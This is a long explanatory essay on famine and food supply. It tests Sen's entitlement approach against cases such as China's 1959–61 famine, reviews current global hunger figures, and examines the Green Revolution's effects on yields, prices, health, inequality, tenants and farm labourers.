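Prices and wages explain very little about China's famine of 1959 to 1961, the deadliest on record. Estimates range from about 16 million to 45 million deaths, mostly in the countryside. Peasants worked on collective farms and could eat only what was left after the state took its quota of grain. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise rapidly, local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist, and the state based its quotas on those reports. Official figures show that grain output fell by about 15% in 1959, and the state took roughly two fifths of that year's crop.

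In 2015 Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found that, during the famine years, death rates were higher in rural areas that produced more food per head. They attribute this to quotas that took a larger share from productive areas and did not adjust when harvests fell. For example, two villages might each need 60 tonnes to live on. One expects to harvest 100 tonnes and owes the state 40, and the other expects 70 and owes 10. If both harvests are a fifth smaller than expected, the more productive village grows 80 and keeps 40, while the other grows 56 and keeps 46. Together they grow 136 tonnes, more than the 120 they need, but both go hungry, and the more productive village has less to eat.

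The economist Erhun Kula thought that China's famine refuted Sen because townspeople had higher incomes than peasants but suffered more. Osmani replies that income doesn't help people who cannot turn it into food. Kula also seems to have been wrong about who suffered more, since the state supplied the cities first and most deaths occurred in villages. The famine fits a broad version of the entitlement account, in which a claim on food can depend on state rules as well as on the market. Output also fell sharply, which Osmani accepts as a major cause.

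### War and disease

Alex de Waal's objection about soldiers who seize grain is part of a wider criticism of Sen. As Gasper summarises it, de Waal's view is that Sen neglected violence and the breakdown of social life, and treated victims as more passive than they were in the African famines of the 1980s. Some people ate less than they could have because they were trying to keep their animals. Their entitlement sets included the meals they could have bought by selling those animals, but the sale might have left them without a livelihood the following year.

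Most famine victims die of disease, which has causes of its own. In Bengal, deaths from starvation peaked in the late summer and autumn of 1943, but the overall death rate peaked in December, while farmers were bringing in an outstanding winter crop. Cholera, malaria and smallpox kept killing people well into 1944. Sen replies that the loss of food started the epidemics, and in Bengal it probably did. In Darfur in 1984 and 1985, however, de Waal found that dirty water and crowding explained deaths better than poverty did, so grain alone would not have saved many of the people who died there.

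### How much of Sen's argument survives

Osmani defends Sen generally by arguing that Sen never offered a single cause of famine, and that a shortage is one of several things that can destroy people's entitlements. A famine with a bad harvest therefore does not refute Sen, but hardly any other famine could either, because his scheme is a tautology, as Reddy and Daoud accept. De Waal complains that it has little substance as a causal theory, and Gasper calls it a general frame rather than a detailed explanation. They are right that it classifies famines but does not explain them by itself.

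Other critics say that the approach covers only the immediate trigger of a famine and ignores how people became so vulnerable. The Bengal survey partly supports this criticism, because the occupations that lost most in the famine were largely the ones already sinking into poverty between 1939 and 1943. Sen's method allows for the study of earlier causes but does not specify how far back to go.

Sen claimed only that famines can happen without a fall in the food supply. Some readers have taken him to mean that they usually do, which these cases do not support. Bangladesh is a fairly good example of a famine without such a fall, Bengal is disputed, and the food supply collapsed locally in Wollo and nationally in China. Sen also chose his own cases, so even four clear examples would not show that famines usually happen this way.

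The weaker claim, that the food supply alone does not determine who eats, holds up well in every case, even where food was plainly short. Bellemare (2013), in *Sen on Famine (and a Reflection on Hunger)*, quotes Sen on Ireland in December 1846, after blight had ruined the potato crop. A relief inspector in Skibbereen, where people were starving, found the market "plentifully supplied with meat, bread, fish". But the claim has a limit, as Bowbrick points out. Some shortages are so severe that people would starve however fairly the food was shared, and then no change in wages, prices or quotas can feed everyone without more food from outside.

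### Today's hunger and today's harvests

The world as a whole is nowhere near that limit. Farmers harvested a record of about 3 billion tonnes of cereals in 2025. That is about a kilo a day per person, or roughly 3,500 calories, before counting any other food. Much of it goes to animals, fuel and waste, but a shortage in the total harvest is not why people go hungry.

*The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026*, which the World Food Programme publishes with four other UN agencies, estimates that 645 million people went hungry in 2025. That was 7.8% of the world's population, down from 8.6% in 2022. The estimate is less direct than a headcount because it is partly calculated from each country's average food supply and how unequally people share it.

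The improvement has been uneven. Onmanorama (2026) reports from the same study that Africa has overtaken Asia in the number of hungry people, with about 309 million to Asia's 292 million. Many more people are not counted as hungry but cannot rely on getting enough good food. UN News (2026) reports that 56.6% of people in Africa face moderate or severe food insecurity, compared with 8.7% in Northern America and Europe. Food insecurity persists even in rich countries with plenty of food. According to ScienceAlert, Australia wastes about 312 kilos of food per person each year, while as many as one in eight Australians is food-insecure, mostly for lack of money.

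War is behind the worst cases. The New Nation (2026) reports that analysts confirmed famine in parts of both Gaza and Sudan in 2025, the first year with two confirmed famines since formal famine reporting began. About 266 million people in 47 countries and territories faced acute food insecurity that year, more than twice as many as in 2016, though part of the increase reflects wider monitoring. War can also cause hunger far from the fighting by raising energy and fertiliser prices. UNICEF Canada (2026) reports that UN agencies now expect 510 to 520 million people to be hungry in 2030, up from the 503 million they projected before the latest conflict in the Middle East.

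## What did the Green Revolution do to output, prices and health?

The Yale economist Robert Evenson estimates that developing countries raised their food output per person by 15 to 20% in the second half of the twentieth century, even though their populations grew faster than any had before. Much of the extra food came from the Green Revolution, the spread of new crop varieties, fertiliser and irrigation that began in the mid-1960s. Productivity rose in countries where most of the world's poor people lived, and researchers have had half a century to study how this affected them.

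### The seeds and what they needed

High-yielding varieties, also called modern varieties, are crops that scientists bred to produce more food per hectare. The most important were short types of wheat and rice. When traditional wheat is heavily fertilized, its grain gets too heavy for its long, weak stalk, and the plant falls over. In *Two Blades of Grass*, Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) explain that the short plants had stiffer straw, which could carry the extra weight. The short plants also put more of their energy into grain and less into stalks and leaves.

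The new seeds were therefore most profitable with plenty of fertiliser and reliable water, and farmers with irrigation adopted them first. *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century* (Evenson and Gollin, 2001) reports that the first short rice varieties would have suited only about 35% of India's rice land. Breeders then added resistance to local pests and diseases, and adoption rose above 80%.

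The wheat came from a programme in Mexico led by the American plant scientist Norman Borlaug, who took seeds to India in 1963. By 1970 farmers in India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nepal had planted nearly 10 million hectares of the new wheat, and by 1978 it covered about two thirds of their wheat land. The first major variety of the new rice, IR8, came from the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines. The institute's breeders averaged more than 2,500 crosses a year in its early years, compared with a few dozen in India's national rice programme around 1960. Donors and governments paid for this work, and farmers could save the seed and share it with neighbours.

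The first high-yielding varieties of cassava, sorghum and millet appeared only in the 1980s. Breeders had much less to work with for these crops than for wheat, rice and maize, which scientists in rich countries had already been improving for decades.

### More food and more income

Indian wheat yields rose from 0.86 tonnes per hectare in 1960 to 2.79 tonnes in 2000 (Bharadwaj, Fenske and colleagues, 2018, *The Green Revolution and Infant Mortality in India*). The new seeds did not cause all of this increase, because India also built roads, schools and canals in those years.

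Gollin and colleagues isolate the effect of the new seeds by using the date each crop got its first high-yielding variety. A country's rice and cassava farmers have the same government and much the same economy, so if rice yields grow faster than cassava yields after 1966, when the new rice came out, the seeds are the most likely reason. The comparison covers 16 improved crops in 90 developing countries, along with nine minor crops, such as quinoa and buckwheat, that breeders had largely neglected. Yields of improved and neglected crops followed the same trend before the new varieties appeared. Yields of the improved crop were about 9% ahead ten years after a release and 75% ahead after forty years.

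The next step is to calculate how much each country stood to gain:

G = Σ sₖ · exp(aₖ · tₖ)

Here sₖ is crop k's share of the country's food production in the early 1960s, aₖ is the yearly gain in yield from the new varieties, and tₖ is the number of years since their first release. The yearly gain averaged about 1.3% for cereals and 0.9% for root crops. At those rates, a country that grew only rice would have had yields 77% higher by 2010, while one that grew only cassava, whose first new varieties were released in 1984, would have had yields 26% higher. The average across all the countries was 44%. Because the shares date from before the Green Revolution, good government afterwards could not raise a country's score.

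Gollin and colleagues then compare income growth in countries with high and low scores, giving the score more weight in countries where more people worked on farms. They estimate that a ten-year delay in the Green Revolution would have left GDP per head in the developing world 17% lower in 2010, a loss of $1,273 a person on average and $392 in the countries that are now the least developed. The population would also have been 223 million larger, because families had fewer children as they got richer.

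These effects are very large. In a country with 60% of its workers on farms, the estimates imply that seeds which directly raise yields by 10% raise income per head by about 17%. If farming makes up 40% of such an economy, 10% more crops would directly add only 4%. The rest must come from indirect effects, such as farmers switching to the improved crops, workers moving to better-paid jobs in towns and parents having fewer children to support. Those effects are plausible, but much of rice-growing East Asia was also building export industries at the time, and some of the growth that a crop-based comparison attributes to the seeds may have come from those industries. However, incomes also rose faster in countries that specialised in wheat or maize, and the specialised countries had not been growing significantly faster before 1965.

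### The case that farming crowded out factories

*Agricultural Development and Structural Change, Within and Across Countries* (Moscona, 2019) found no such gain in national income. The paper uses a model based on soil and climate to estimate how much each place could harvest with traditional methods and with modern ones. It measures exposure to the Green Revolution by the gap between these estimates, since places with a large gap had the most to gain.

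Across 271 Indian districts between 1961 and 1981, higher farm productivity raised farm wages relative to crop prices and increased the number of villages with roads and middle schools. It also led to fewer factory jobs and smaller towns. The pattern was similar across countries between 1960 and 1990. Average income did not rise, and it fell in countries that traded a lot.

Better harvests could make a country poorer if it trades freely, because it can then specialise in farming and buy its manufactured goods abroad. If people and firms learn more in factories than in fields, such a country may fall behind over time. A country that trades little has to feed itself, so when its farms become more productive it can spare workers for factories. Moscona found that incomes did rise in the quarter of countries that traded least.

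Moscona attributes part of the disagreement to Gollin and colleagues' 2018 draft, which relied on how quickly farmers adopted the seeds. Farmers in growing economies might adopt them faster, which would make the seeds look more beneficial than they were. The 2021 version uses release dates instead, which answers most of that objection, and follows countries for twenty years longer. Moscona's comparison of countries by openness to trade covers only 72 of them, and the estimates are imprecise. On balance the evidence favours a gain in average income, though the true figure could easily be well below 17%. The district results are harder to dismiss, and they show that a farming boom can raise rural wages without drawing people into better-paid industries.

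### A world without the new seeds

GDP per head is an average, so it can't show whether poor people ate better. Evenson and Gollin studied that question with a computer model of world food markets, in which prices adjust until the amount farmers grow equals the amount people buy. They estimated how much the new varieties had added to each crop's yield in each region. They then removed that contribution from developing countries, left all of rich countries' improvements in place, and used the model to calculate new prices.

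In the model, food crop prices would have been 35 to 66% higher without the Green Revolution. The range reflects uncertainty about whether other improvements, such as better farm management, would have helped as much without the new seeds. Evenson's figures are 29 to 61% for wheat and 80 to 124% for rice. The effect is larger for rice because developing countries grow most of it, while rich countries grow about half the wheat and would have planted more as the price rose. Developing countries would have produced 16 to 19% less food, and rich countries 5 to 7% more.

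When food prices are higher, people eat fewer calories, and the model uses that drop to estimate child malnutrition. Without the Green Revolution, the share of children under six who were malnourished would have been 6 to 8 percentage points higher in developing countries as a whole and 12 to 15 points higher in South Asia. In total, 32 to 42 million more children would have been malnourished.

*Green Revolution Counterfactuals* (Evenson, Rosegrant and colleagues, 2006) estimates that malnutrition in sub-Saharan Africa would have been about 3 points higher without the Green Revolution, even though African farmers had planted little of the new seed. Africans gained mainly because grain was more plentiful and cheaper on world markets.

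The network of research centres that commissioned Evenson and Gollin's study had bred many of the varieties, so it had an interest in the result. A bigger limitation is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the Green Revolution, so the results depend on assumptions about how strongly farmers and shoppers respond to prices. These assumptions make the size of the effect much less certain than its direction.

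### Infant deaths and later health

Studies of births rely less on this kind of model. *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution* (von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues, 2020) matched about 600,000 births in 37 developing countries to the spread of modern crop varieties. It found that the new crops cut infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points, from a baseline of 18%, and that poor households gained more than others.

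UC San Diego's *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World* converts this into 3 to 6 million infant deaths averted a year by 2000. That total depends on the 37 countries resembling the rest of the developing world. Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that an earlier version of the study left out India and found no statistically significant effect in South Asia, where farmers adopted the seeds most widely.

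Bharadwaj and colleagues compared children born in the same Indian district in different years, as the share of land under the new varieties changed. A typical increase in that share (one standard deviation) lowered infant mortality by half a percentage point, from an average of 9.5%. The result was similar among children of the same mother, which rules out the explanation that healthier families had moved to districts with better seeds. Rural and low-caste children benefited more than others, and girls less than boys.

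The evidence on diet is less favourable. *The long shadow of development and political transformations* (Singh, 2025) finds that Indian districts whose climate suited the new wheat and rice produced many more calories but fewer pulses and millets, which are richer in protein and other nutrients. *From Blessing to Burden*, a related paper by Singh, reports that people exposed to the change in early childhood tended to be shorter as adults. They also had higher rates of metabolic syndrome, a group of conditions, including high blood pressure and high blood sugar, that raises the risk of heart disease. *The Curse of Plenty* (Sekhri and Shastry, 2024) finds that in the areas that adopted the new crops most, men born after the crops arrived had more diabetes, and gives suggestive evidence that diet was a reason.

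Fertiliser may also have done harm. IGC's *The Unintended Child Health Consequences of the Green Revolution in India* describes a study that matched measurements of farm chemicals in rivers and wells to surveys of children's health, and linked exposure around conception to more infant deaths. The fall in infant mortality that Bharadwaj and colleagues estimated is net of any such harm in the districts they studied.

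Both sets of findings can be true, because cheap calories can keep a baby alive without giving her a good diet for the next fifteen years. The fall in mortality may even explain some of the difference in height, since frail children who would once have died survived to be counted as adults. It would explain the diabetes less easily. More rice was still a large improvement for a family at risk of losing a child, but policy could have reduced the harm from poor diets, for instance by supporting research on pulses earlier.

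### Why cheaper grain hurts some farmers

Falling food prices help people who buy food, but they also reduce what farmers are paid. Evenson describes a market in which some farmers can use a new technology and others cannot, perhaps because the seed does not suit their soil or they have no irrigation.

Suppose every farmer spends 80 to grow a sack of grain and sells it for 100, a margin of 20. Then some farmers get better seed, and their cost falls to 56. They grow more, but buyers will take the extra grain only at a lower price, so the price falls to 85. Buyers treat all the grain as the same, so every farmer has to accept that price. The farmers with the new seed now make 29 a sack. Those without it still spend 80, so their margin falls from 20 to 5, even though they work as hard and harvest as much as before.

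A landless family that spends 60% of its income on grain can now buy the same amount for 15% less, which saves it 9% of its income even though it plants none of the new seed. The opposite happened to Bengal's labourers in 1943, when a day's wages bought less and less rice.

How far the price falls depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage increase in the amount people buy when the price falls by 1%. For a staple such as rice it is usually well below 1, because people who already have enough rice do not eat much more when it gets cheaper. The fall to 85 fits an elasticity of 0.4 if adopters add 6% to the total supply, since 6 divided by 0.4 is 15. In the table, the extra supply stays at 6% and the other numbers change.

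| | Price | Adopter's margin | Non-adopter's margin | Landless family saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new seed | 100 | 20 | 20 | – |
| Elasticity 0.4 | 85 | 29 | 5 | 9% of income |
| Elasticity 0.2 | 70 | 14 | −10 | 18% of income |
| Elasticity 1 | 94 | 38 | 14 | 3.6% of income |
| World market fixes the price | 100 | 44 | 20 | Nothing |

When the elasticity is only 0.2, even the adopters earn less per sack than they did before anyone had the seed. Each would still choose the seed, because without it they would lose 10 on every sack. In practice the price probably would not fall that far, since farmers who lose money plant less or give up. Evenson expects the price to fall eventually by as much as the cost of growing grain, as other farmers adopt the seed or leave the market. Most of the benefit then goes to the people who eat the grain. Evenson and Gollin write in *Assessing the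 impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000* that farmers gained only where their costs fell by more than prices did.

Trade changes who gains. When a small country sells grain on a large world market, its output hardly affects the price, so farmers who adopt the seed keep the whole saving and its other farmers lose nothing. Its landless families don't get cheaper food, though they may find more work. But if farmers abroad adopt the seed and the world price falls to 85, local farmers without it are left with a margin of 5, while local buyers save as much as buyers anywhere. Many African farmers were in this position in the 1960s and 1970s, when improved varieties added only about a tenth as much to yields in sub-Saharan Africa as in Asia.

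Many poor farmers eat much of what they grow, which protects them. Take three farmers without the new seed, who each need 8 sacks a year to feed their families. When the price falls by 15, each one's gain or loss is 15 times the difference between the sacks they buy and the sacks they sell:

- **A farmer who harvests 20 sacks** sells 12 and loses 180.
- **A farmer who harvests 10** sells 2 and loses only 30.
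- **A farmer who harvests 6** has to buy 2, and so gains 30.

The last of these is a net food buyer, someone who buys more food than she sells. She gains when other people adopt the seed, even though she is a farmer. An adopter who eats her whole crop also gains, because she saves 24 on each sack and the price does not affect her.

The landless family's 9% holds only if its income stays the same. A family that works for a farmer whose margin has fallen to 5 may lose days of work. Evenson cites research on rice farming which found that workers can avoid much of this loss if they are able to move to places where the new seeds have created jobs. Landowners in the places they leave cannot move their land, so they bear more of the cost.

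### How much of the gain came through prices

World food prices fell by about 35% between 1965 and 2000, after adjusting for inflation. If prices in 2000 would have been 35 to 66% higher without the Green Revolution, they would have been between 12% below and 8% above their 1965 level. On those figures, the new seeds account for about two thirds of the fall at the low end of the range and all of it at the high end.

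A poor family that spent 60% of its income on grain in 2000 would have needed 81% to buy the same amount at prices 35% higher, and almost all of its income at prices 66% higher. In practice, families would have eaten less or switched to cheaper foods, and village prices do not follow world prices exactly, partly because governments control them. Even so, few poor families could have expected their wages to rise enough to make up the difference.

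The statistical studies mostly miss this benefit. Bharadwaj and colleagues compare Indian districts, so they can't detect the effect of a nationwide fall in the price of rice, which helps children in every district. Their comparison mainly captures the effect of higher local incomes, and perhaps of cheaper food where grain did not travel far. The larger benefit for rural children is consistent with this. Gollin and colleagues likewise say that their calculations leave out effects through international prices and trade. These studies therefore show that farm incomes mattered, but not that they mattered more than prices.

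One set of estimates suggests a smaller role for prices. Evenson and colleagues looked at what raised calories per head in developing countries, where the average rose from 2,218 a day in 1970 to 2,460 in 2000. Multiplying each estimated effect by the change in its cause gives a rough breakdown of those extra 242 calories. Men's schooling accounts for about 115, the spread of modern varieties for about 62, and lower world grain prices for only about 14. But world prices fell for every country at once, so their effect is hard to separate from that of other changes over those thirty years, including schooling. The 62 calories attributed to modern varieties also include any effect they had through lower local prices.

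How much people gained from lower grain prices probably depended on how they got their food. For the urban poor, landless labourers and farmers who bought more than they sold, cheaper grain was probably the largest benefit, and for many people far from the adopting areas it was nearly the only one. Small farmers who had the seeds and sold part of their crop gained mostly from lower costs and bigger harvests. Where wages rose, as Moscona found in India, rural labourers in adopting districts gained from both higher pay and cheaper grain. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of the total gain that came through prices.

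### The argument that it did little to reduce hunger

Some critics doubt that the Green Revolution did much for the hungry. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP), an American group that campaigns on farming and trade, argues in *I’m sorry, but saying that the Green Revolution saved millions of lives* that it was not a main cause of falling hunger. IATP draws on Sen's point that people can go hungry when there is enough food, and objects that hunger falling as harvests rose does not prove that one caused the other.

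Its best evidence is a study by the economists Lisa Smith and Lawrence Haddad, who attributed 54% of the fall in child malnutrition between 1970 and 1995 to women's education and status. IATP adds that the number of malnourished people outside China rose between 1970 and 1990, even though the world was producing more food per person. It credits China's progress largely to land redistribution and rural education. It also suggests that India mainly replaced cheap American wheat with its own and might not have starved without the new seeds.

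IATP is right that a bigger harvest does not feed people by itself, and about schooling, which also has the largest effect in the calorie estimates above. But greater food supplies per person can still be a main cause without being the largest one. Smith and Haddad credited them with about a quarter of the improvement. Schooling and harvests are also partly linked, since Moscona found that literacy and access to middle schools improved more in the Indian districts where farm productivity rose most.

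The rise in the number of malnourished people outside China is weak evidence, because the population was growing quickly and, as IATP acknowledges, the proportion did not rise. Evenson and Gollin reply to critics that the fair comparison is with what would have happened to those larger populations without the new varieties. Later studies of infant mortality, which IATP could not have considered, compare places and birth years instead of relying on two national trends that happened to move together.

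The claim about American wheat is harder to judge. Without the Green Revolution, rich countries would certainly have grown and exported more, and in the simulation their food exports to developing countries are 27 to 30% higher. The extra exports would have replaced only part of the lost harvest, and the importing countries would have had to pay higher prices or rely on aid. Aid could stop quickly, as it did for Bangladesh in 1974.

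## Who gained and who was left out of the Green Revolution?

Cheaper grain helped most people who had to buy it, but this does not show how landlords, tenants and labourers shared the gains. By the early 1970s many scholars expected the rural poor to lose. They thought large farmers would adopt the seeds first, use the profits to buy out their neighbours and evict their tenants, and then buy tractors to replace labourers. Osmani (1993) points out in *Growth and Entitlements* that these critics were already reasoning about entitlements, though without using the word, because they saw that more grain in the district would not feed a family that had lost its land or its work.

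Osmani also complains that they often mistook growing inequality for growing poverty. If a large farmer's income rises from 100 to 200 and a small farmer's from 20 to 25, the small farmer falls further behind, a relative loss, but is better off than before. If his income instead falls to 15, he suffers an absolute loss.

### Large and small farms

Farmers could plant the new seeds in any quantity, so the seeds themselves did not favour large farms. But small farmers were short of complements, the other things a technology needs to be useful. They had to pay for seed, fertiliser and water months before the harvest, and banks preferred to lend to people with more land. Nobody sold them reliable crop insurance, so a failed experiment could leave a small farmer without food, when a large farmer would lose only some profit. Water also cost more per hectare on small farms. If a pump costs 1,000,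 that is 100 per hectare on a ten-hectare farm and 1,000 on a one-hectare farm.

*Income Distribution Effects of Green Revolution in India* (Prahladachar, 1982) describes government surveys from 1967 to 1970 in which, as critics had feared, the share of farmers planting the new varieties rose with farm size. This held for all five crops in all three years. Another analysis found a significant link between farm size and adoption in 17 of 20 areas. Even in two districts of Andhra Pradesh where almost all the land was irrigated, small farmers lagged, perhaps because of the cost or the risk.

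The gap then closed faster than most people had expected. In Punjab, nearly all farmers in every farm-size group were growing the new varieties by 1969–70. A survey of 25,000 Indian farmers in 1975–76 found, in 14 of 17 states, no clear link between farm size and the area planted with new rice varieties. Ruttan (2002), in *Controversy About Agricultural Technology*, reports on a study of 36 rice villages across Asia. Small farmers were significantly behind in only one, a village in Andhra Pradesh with very unequal landholdings, and on average they adopted the new varieties slightly sooner than large farmers.

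These results are less informative about how far the seeds had spread. According to Prahladachar, a study of 27 rice-growing blocks (subdivisions of districts) in India found that the new varieties covered more than half the rice land in only three of them, even after a decade of official promotion.

Osmani gives two main reasons why small farmers caught up. First, the new varieties came to seem less risky, because farmers had watched their neighbours bring in good harvests year after year, and because irrigated fields of the new varieties proved more dependable than rain-fed fields of the old ones. Second, credit and inputs became easier to get. Farm credit societies in Punjab lent about as much per hectare as the Indian average in 1960–61 and twice as much by 1977–78. Bangladesh paid more than half the cost of fertiliser in the early years and still paid over 90% of the cost of deep wells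 in the early 1980s.

Some bank credit reached small farmers indirectly, because large farmers borrowed it cheaply and lent it on at a higher rate. Osmani defends these large farmers as useful middlemen, and they probably were, but their loans were expensive. Prahladachar reports that farmers in three northern districts often had to borrow from moneylenders and big landlords at 18 to 40% interest, which must have taken a good part of what they earned from the seeds.

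Farmers who adopted the new seeds late did not necessarily catch up in income. Lipton and Longhurst (1985), in *Modern Varieties, International Agricultural Research, and the Poor*, note that late adopters gained much less than early ones, who had sold their bigger crops before prices fell. They also think that hundreds of studies, including some of Lipton's own, asked the wrong question by comparing small farms with large ones. A family with one irrigated hectare and a shop may be better off than a family of ten with three dry hectares. They wanted to know instead whether families with little land and income per member fell behind, but hardly anyone had collected the data to answer that.

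### Why the studies disagree

The best-known review of this literature, Freebairn's *Did the Green Revolution Concentrate Incomes?* (1995), covered just over 300 studies published between 1970 and 1989. About 80% of the studies that reached a conclusion about inequality reported that it had grown. Nearly half reached no conclusion, so those reporting an increase were roughly 40% of all the studies.

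Researchers' conclusions depended partly on who they were and how they worked. Western authors, general essays and studies covering several countries were more likely to report growing inequality than Asian authors, case studies and research on India and the Philippines.

Freebairn's result is a count of publications, so an essay repeating somebody else's finding counts as much as a survey of a thousand farms. It also concerns inequality, so it cannot show how often the poor became poorer. Kerr and Kolavalli (1999), in *Impact of Agricultural Research on Poverty Alleviation*, found that comparatively few studies mentioned other factors that might have changed people's incomes, let alone controlled for them. Still, the later studies Freebairn counted were no more favourable than the earlier ones, so his result does not just reflect early alarm, and it is some evidence against the view that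 small farmers caught up. A better test of that view is to study the same place again at a later date.

Researchers studied this in North Arcot, a district of Tamil Nadu in southern India. A survey in 1973–74 found that farmers with pumps led in adopting the new rice, and that far fewer small farmers could afford a pump. When another team returned about a decade later, nearly all farmers had adopted the new varieties. Hazell and Ramasamy report in *The Green Revolution reconsidered* that small farmers and landless labourers had gained proportionally as much as large farmers. The richest families still gained most in absolute terms because they started with more.

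Both surveys can be right. Ruttan explains that when only a few farmers have a new seed, they add too little grain to lower the price and hire too few people to raise the wage, so they keep nearly all the profit. As the seed spreads, competition passes some of that profit on to people who buy grain and, where workers are scarce, to labourers. An early survey therefore catches the early adopters when their profits are highest. A late survey can miss families who have since given up and left, unless someone traces them.

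The choice of years to compare can also reverse a result. In a study that Osmani discusses, Pranab Bardhan compared farm labourers in Punjab in 1964–65 and 1974–75 and found that their real wages, employment and wage income had fallen. But 1974–75 was a year of drought and high inflation across India. In one inflation-adjusted series, Punjab wages averaged 2.67 rupees a day up to 1968–69 and 3.39 over the next five years, then fell to 2.54 in 1974–75.

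Sudipto Mundle used the same national survey and the same two years as Bardhan, but counted all of a family's income instead of wages alone. He found that income per person in labourers' families had risen by about 50%. His measure is the better guide to welfare, though it cannot show how much of the rise came from the seeds.

### Did large farmers buy out small ones?

Large farmers did want more land once it paid better, and its price went up. Osmani argues that this would have led poor families to sell less land, because most of them sold only in an emergency, when they needed a particular sum:

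land sold = cash needed ÷ price of land

A family that needs 600 for medical treatment has to sell 0.6 hectares if land is worth 1,000 a hectare, but only 0.4 if it is worth 1,500.

The best evidence comes from 14 villages in Punjab, where a researcher checked the official records of land sales against interviews with the buyers and sellers. Sales grew by 7.9% a year before 1966–67 and shrank by 1.1% a year afterwards. Slower population growth in Punjab may explain part of the change. In Bangladesh, small farmers in villages that had adopted the new methods sold about 2% of their land, compared with 5% in villages that had not.

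More recent research also fails to find that large farms absorbed small ones, but its findings about the small farms are less encouraging. *Farming on the Margin* (2024) compares Indian districts using a method meant to separate the effect of the seeds from other differences between them. Where the seeds spread, the number of very small farms rose, while the number of large farms and the total area of farmland did not change. This is likely because small farms were divided among more people as land became more productive. However, the paper's simulation of India as a whole suggests that without the Green Revolution, food would have cost more and even more people would have ended up on tiny farms.

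*The Green Revolution and Rural Inequality* (Bevis, 2024) presents early results, described as work in progress, which suggest that the new seeds increased inequality in landholding, rural income and the schooling of rural women and girls. The subdivision of farms among heirs may help to explain these results, since it can make landholding more unequal even if nobody sells land. If two heirs divide a one-hectare farm equally while a neighbour keeps his 20 hectares, his farm goes from 20 times the size of the original farm to 40 times the size of each of theirs.

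Small farms also seem to have lost part of their productivity advantage. They had traditionally grown more per hectare than large farms, mainly because families work hard on their own land and need no supervision. In *Did the Indian Green Revolution Change the Farm Size–Productivity Relationship?*, Chandio and Bevis (2026) followed more than 5,000 Indian farm households from 1971 to 1999. By 1999, both the smallest and the largest farms outperformed those in between. The spread of the new seeds appears to have caused this change by leading large farms to hire more labour and use more machinery.

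*Are There Too Many Farms in the World?* (Foster and Rosenzweig, 2017) attributes the same U-shape to the cost of hiring workers and the capacity of machines. A very small farm needs few outside workers. A medium-sized farm has to find and hire them, but only a large farm can make full use of a big machine.

Chandio and Bevis also find that the seeds may have made the smallest farms less likely to grow into medium-sized ones. This kind of loss would not appear in records of land sales, because the family keeps the land it had.

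### Tenants

Osmani argues that land farmed by tenants also became more profitable, in answer to critics who expected rising profits to lead landlords to evict their tenants. A landlord who farms for himself has to hire labourers, who earn the same however carefully they weed, so he must pay someone to watch them. A tenant keeps part of the crop, so he has his own reason to take care. The new varieties needed more careful planting, weeding and watering than the old ones, which should have made tenants more attractive to landlords.

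There is some evidence that tenant farmers took up the new rice. In its main season in Bangladesh, 35% of the farmers who grew it rented land, compared with 16% of those growing traditional rice. In West Bengal, landlords shared the costs in nearly two thirds of cases, and many lent their tenants money, often without interest. But these figures compare different farmers at one time, so we can't tell from them how many former tenants had already lost their land and were not counted.

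Tenancy declined in most of South Asia, and landlords evicted many tenants. Osmani puts much of the blame on laws that promised tenants stronger rights, which frightened landlords into taking their land back first. In Sri Lanka, landlords evicted tenants as often in the wet zone, which had few tractors, as in the dry zone, which had many. In the Indian Punjab, most evictions happened before the new seeds arrived. Tractors there led some larger farmers to start renting land from small owners to make fuller use of their machines.

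A tenant who stayed could lose much of the gain to higher rent. Ruttan does not deny that rents rose in many areas where the new varieties spread, while wages stayed flat or fell. He attributes this mainly to population growth, which left more people competing for each field. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means landowners were in a strong position to collect any gains from the new seeds.

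### Labourers, seeds and tractors

Landless labourers had no fields of their own to plant, so the new seeds affected them mainly through the amount of work available and the wages it paid. The seeds created work because bigger crops took longer to weed and harvest, and because the new varieties ripened sooner, which often let farmers with irrigation grow a second crop. Ruttan cites data from several parts of Asia in which a hectare of new rice took 10 to 50% more labour than a hectare of traditional rice. Osmani reports surveys in Bangladesh in which hired labour rose by 50 to 80%. Hired labour rose more than family labour because most of the extra work came in the busiest weeks, when families were already working as much as they could.

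Tractors, by contrast, reduced the need for labour. Suppose a hectare of traditional rice takes 100 days of work, the new seed raises that to 130, and a tractor then saves 25. Labourers would have 105 days of work, slightly more than with traditional rice but much less than with the new seed alone. Osmani's review of the evidence found a similar pattern in India, where seeds and tractors together generally increased the demand for hired workers, but by less than seeds did where there were no tractors. In Sri Lanka, demand may have fallen.

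Cline (1973), in *Interrelationships Between Agricultural Strategy and Rural Income Distribution*, had already identified mechanisation as the farm policy most likely to concentrate rural income. The new seeds are responsible for this effect only if they led farmers to adopt tractors, and the early evidence suggests that they did not. In the Asian villages that Ruttan describes, large farmers had started using tractors before the new rice arrived, and tractor adoption did not accelerate as the rice spread. Sri Lankan farmers were ploughing 36% of main-season rice land by tractor in 1961–62, at least a decade before the new varieties, partly because a Marxist agriculture minister wanted large collective farms.

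Tractors did little to raise yields or, in South Asia, the number of crops grown each year. Osmani concludes that many farmers bought them because governments had made them cheap through subsidies, low tariffs and easy credit.

Chandio and Bevis, whose data run to 1999, do link the new seeds to mechanisation on large farms. Lipton and Longhurst suggest how both findings could be true. Farm employment rose clearly from about 1965 to 1975, as the seeds spread. Employers short of workers then lobbied successfully for cheaper credit, fuel and tractor hire. If that is right, the seeds helped bring in tractors by making labour scarce for employers who had political influence. Seeds and tractors can be treated as separate causes in the first decade of the Green Revolution, but less easily after that.

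Despite the extra work, real wages stagnated or rose only a little in most areas that adopted the seeds rapidly, according to Renkow (1994) in *Technology, production environment, and household income*. He lists high unemployment, population growth and migration into these areas as possible reasons, and adds that labourers may still have earned more than they would have without the seeds.

*The Green Revolution* (Hayami and Ruttan, 1984) emphasizes population growth. The number of farm workers in South and Southeast Asia was growing by 1 to 2.5% a year, while farmland grew by about 1% or less, and much of the new land was poor. With more people on each hectare, wages tend to fall and rents to rise unless something makes the land more productive. The paper presents the new seeds as partly offsetting this pressure on wages and rents.

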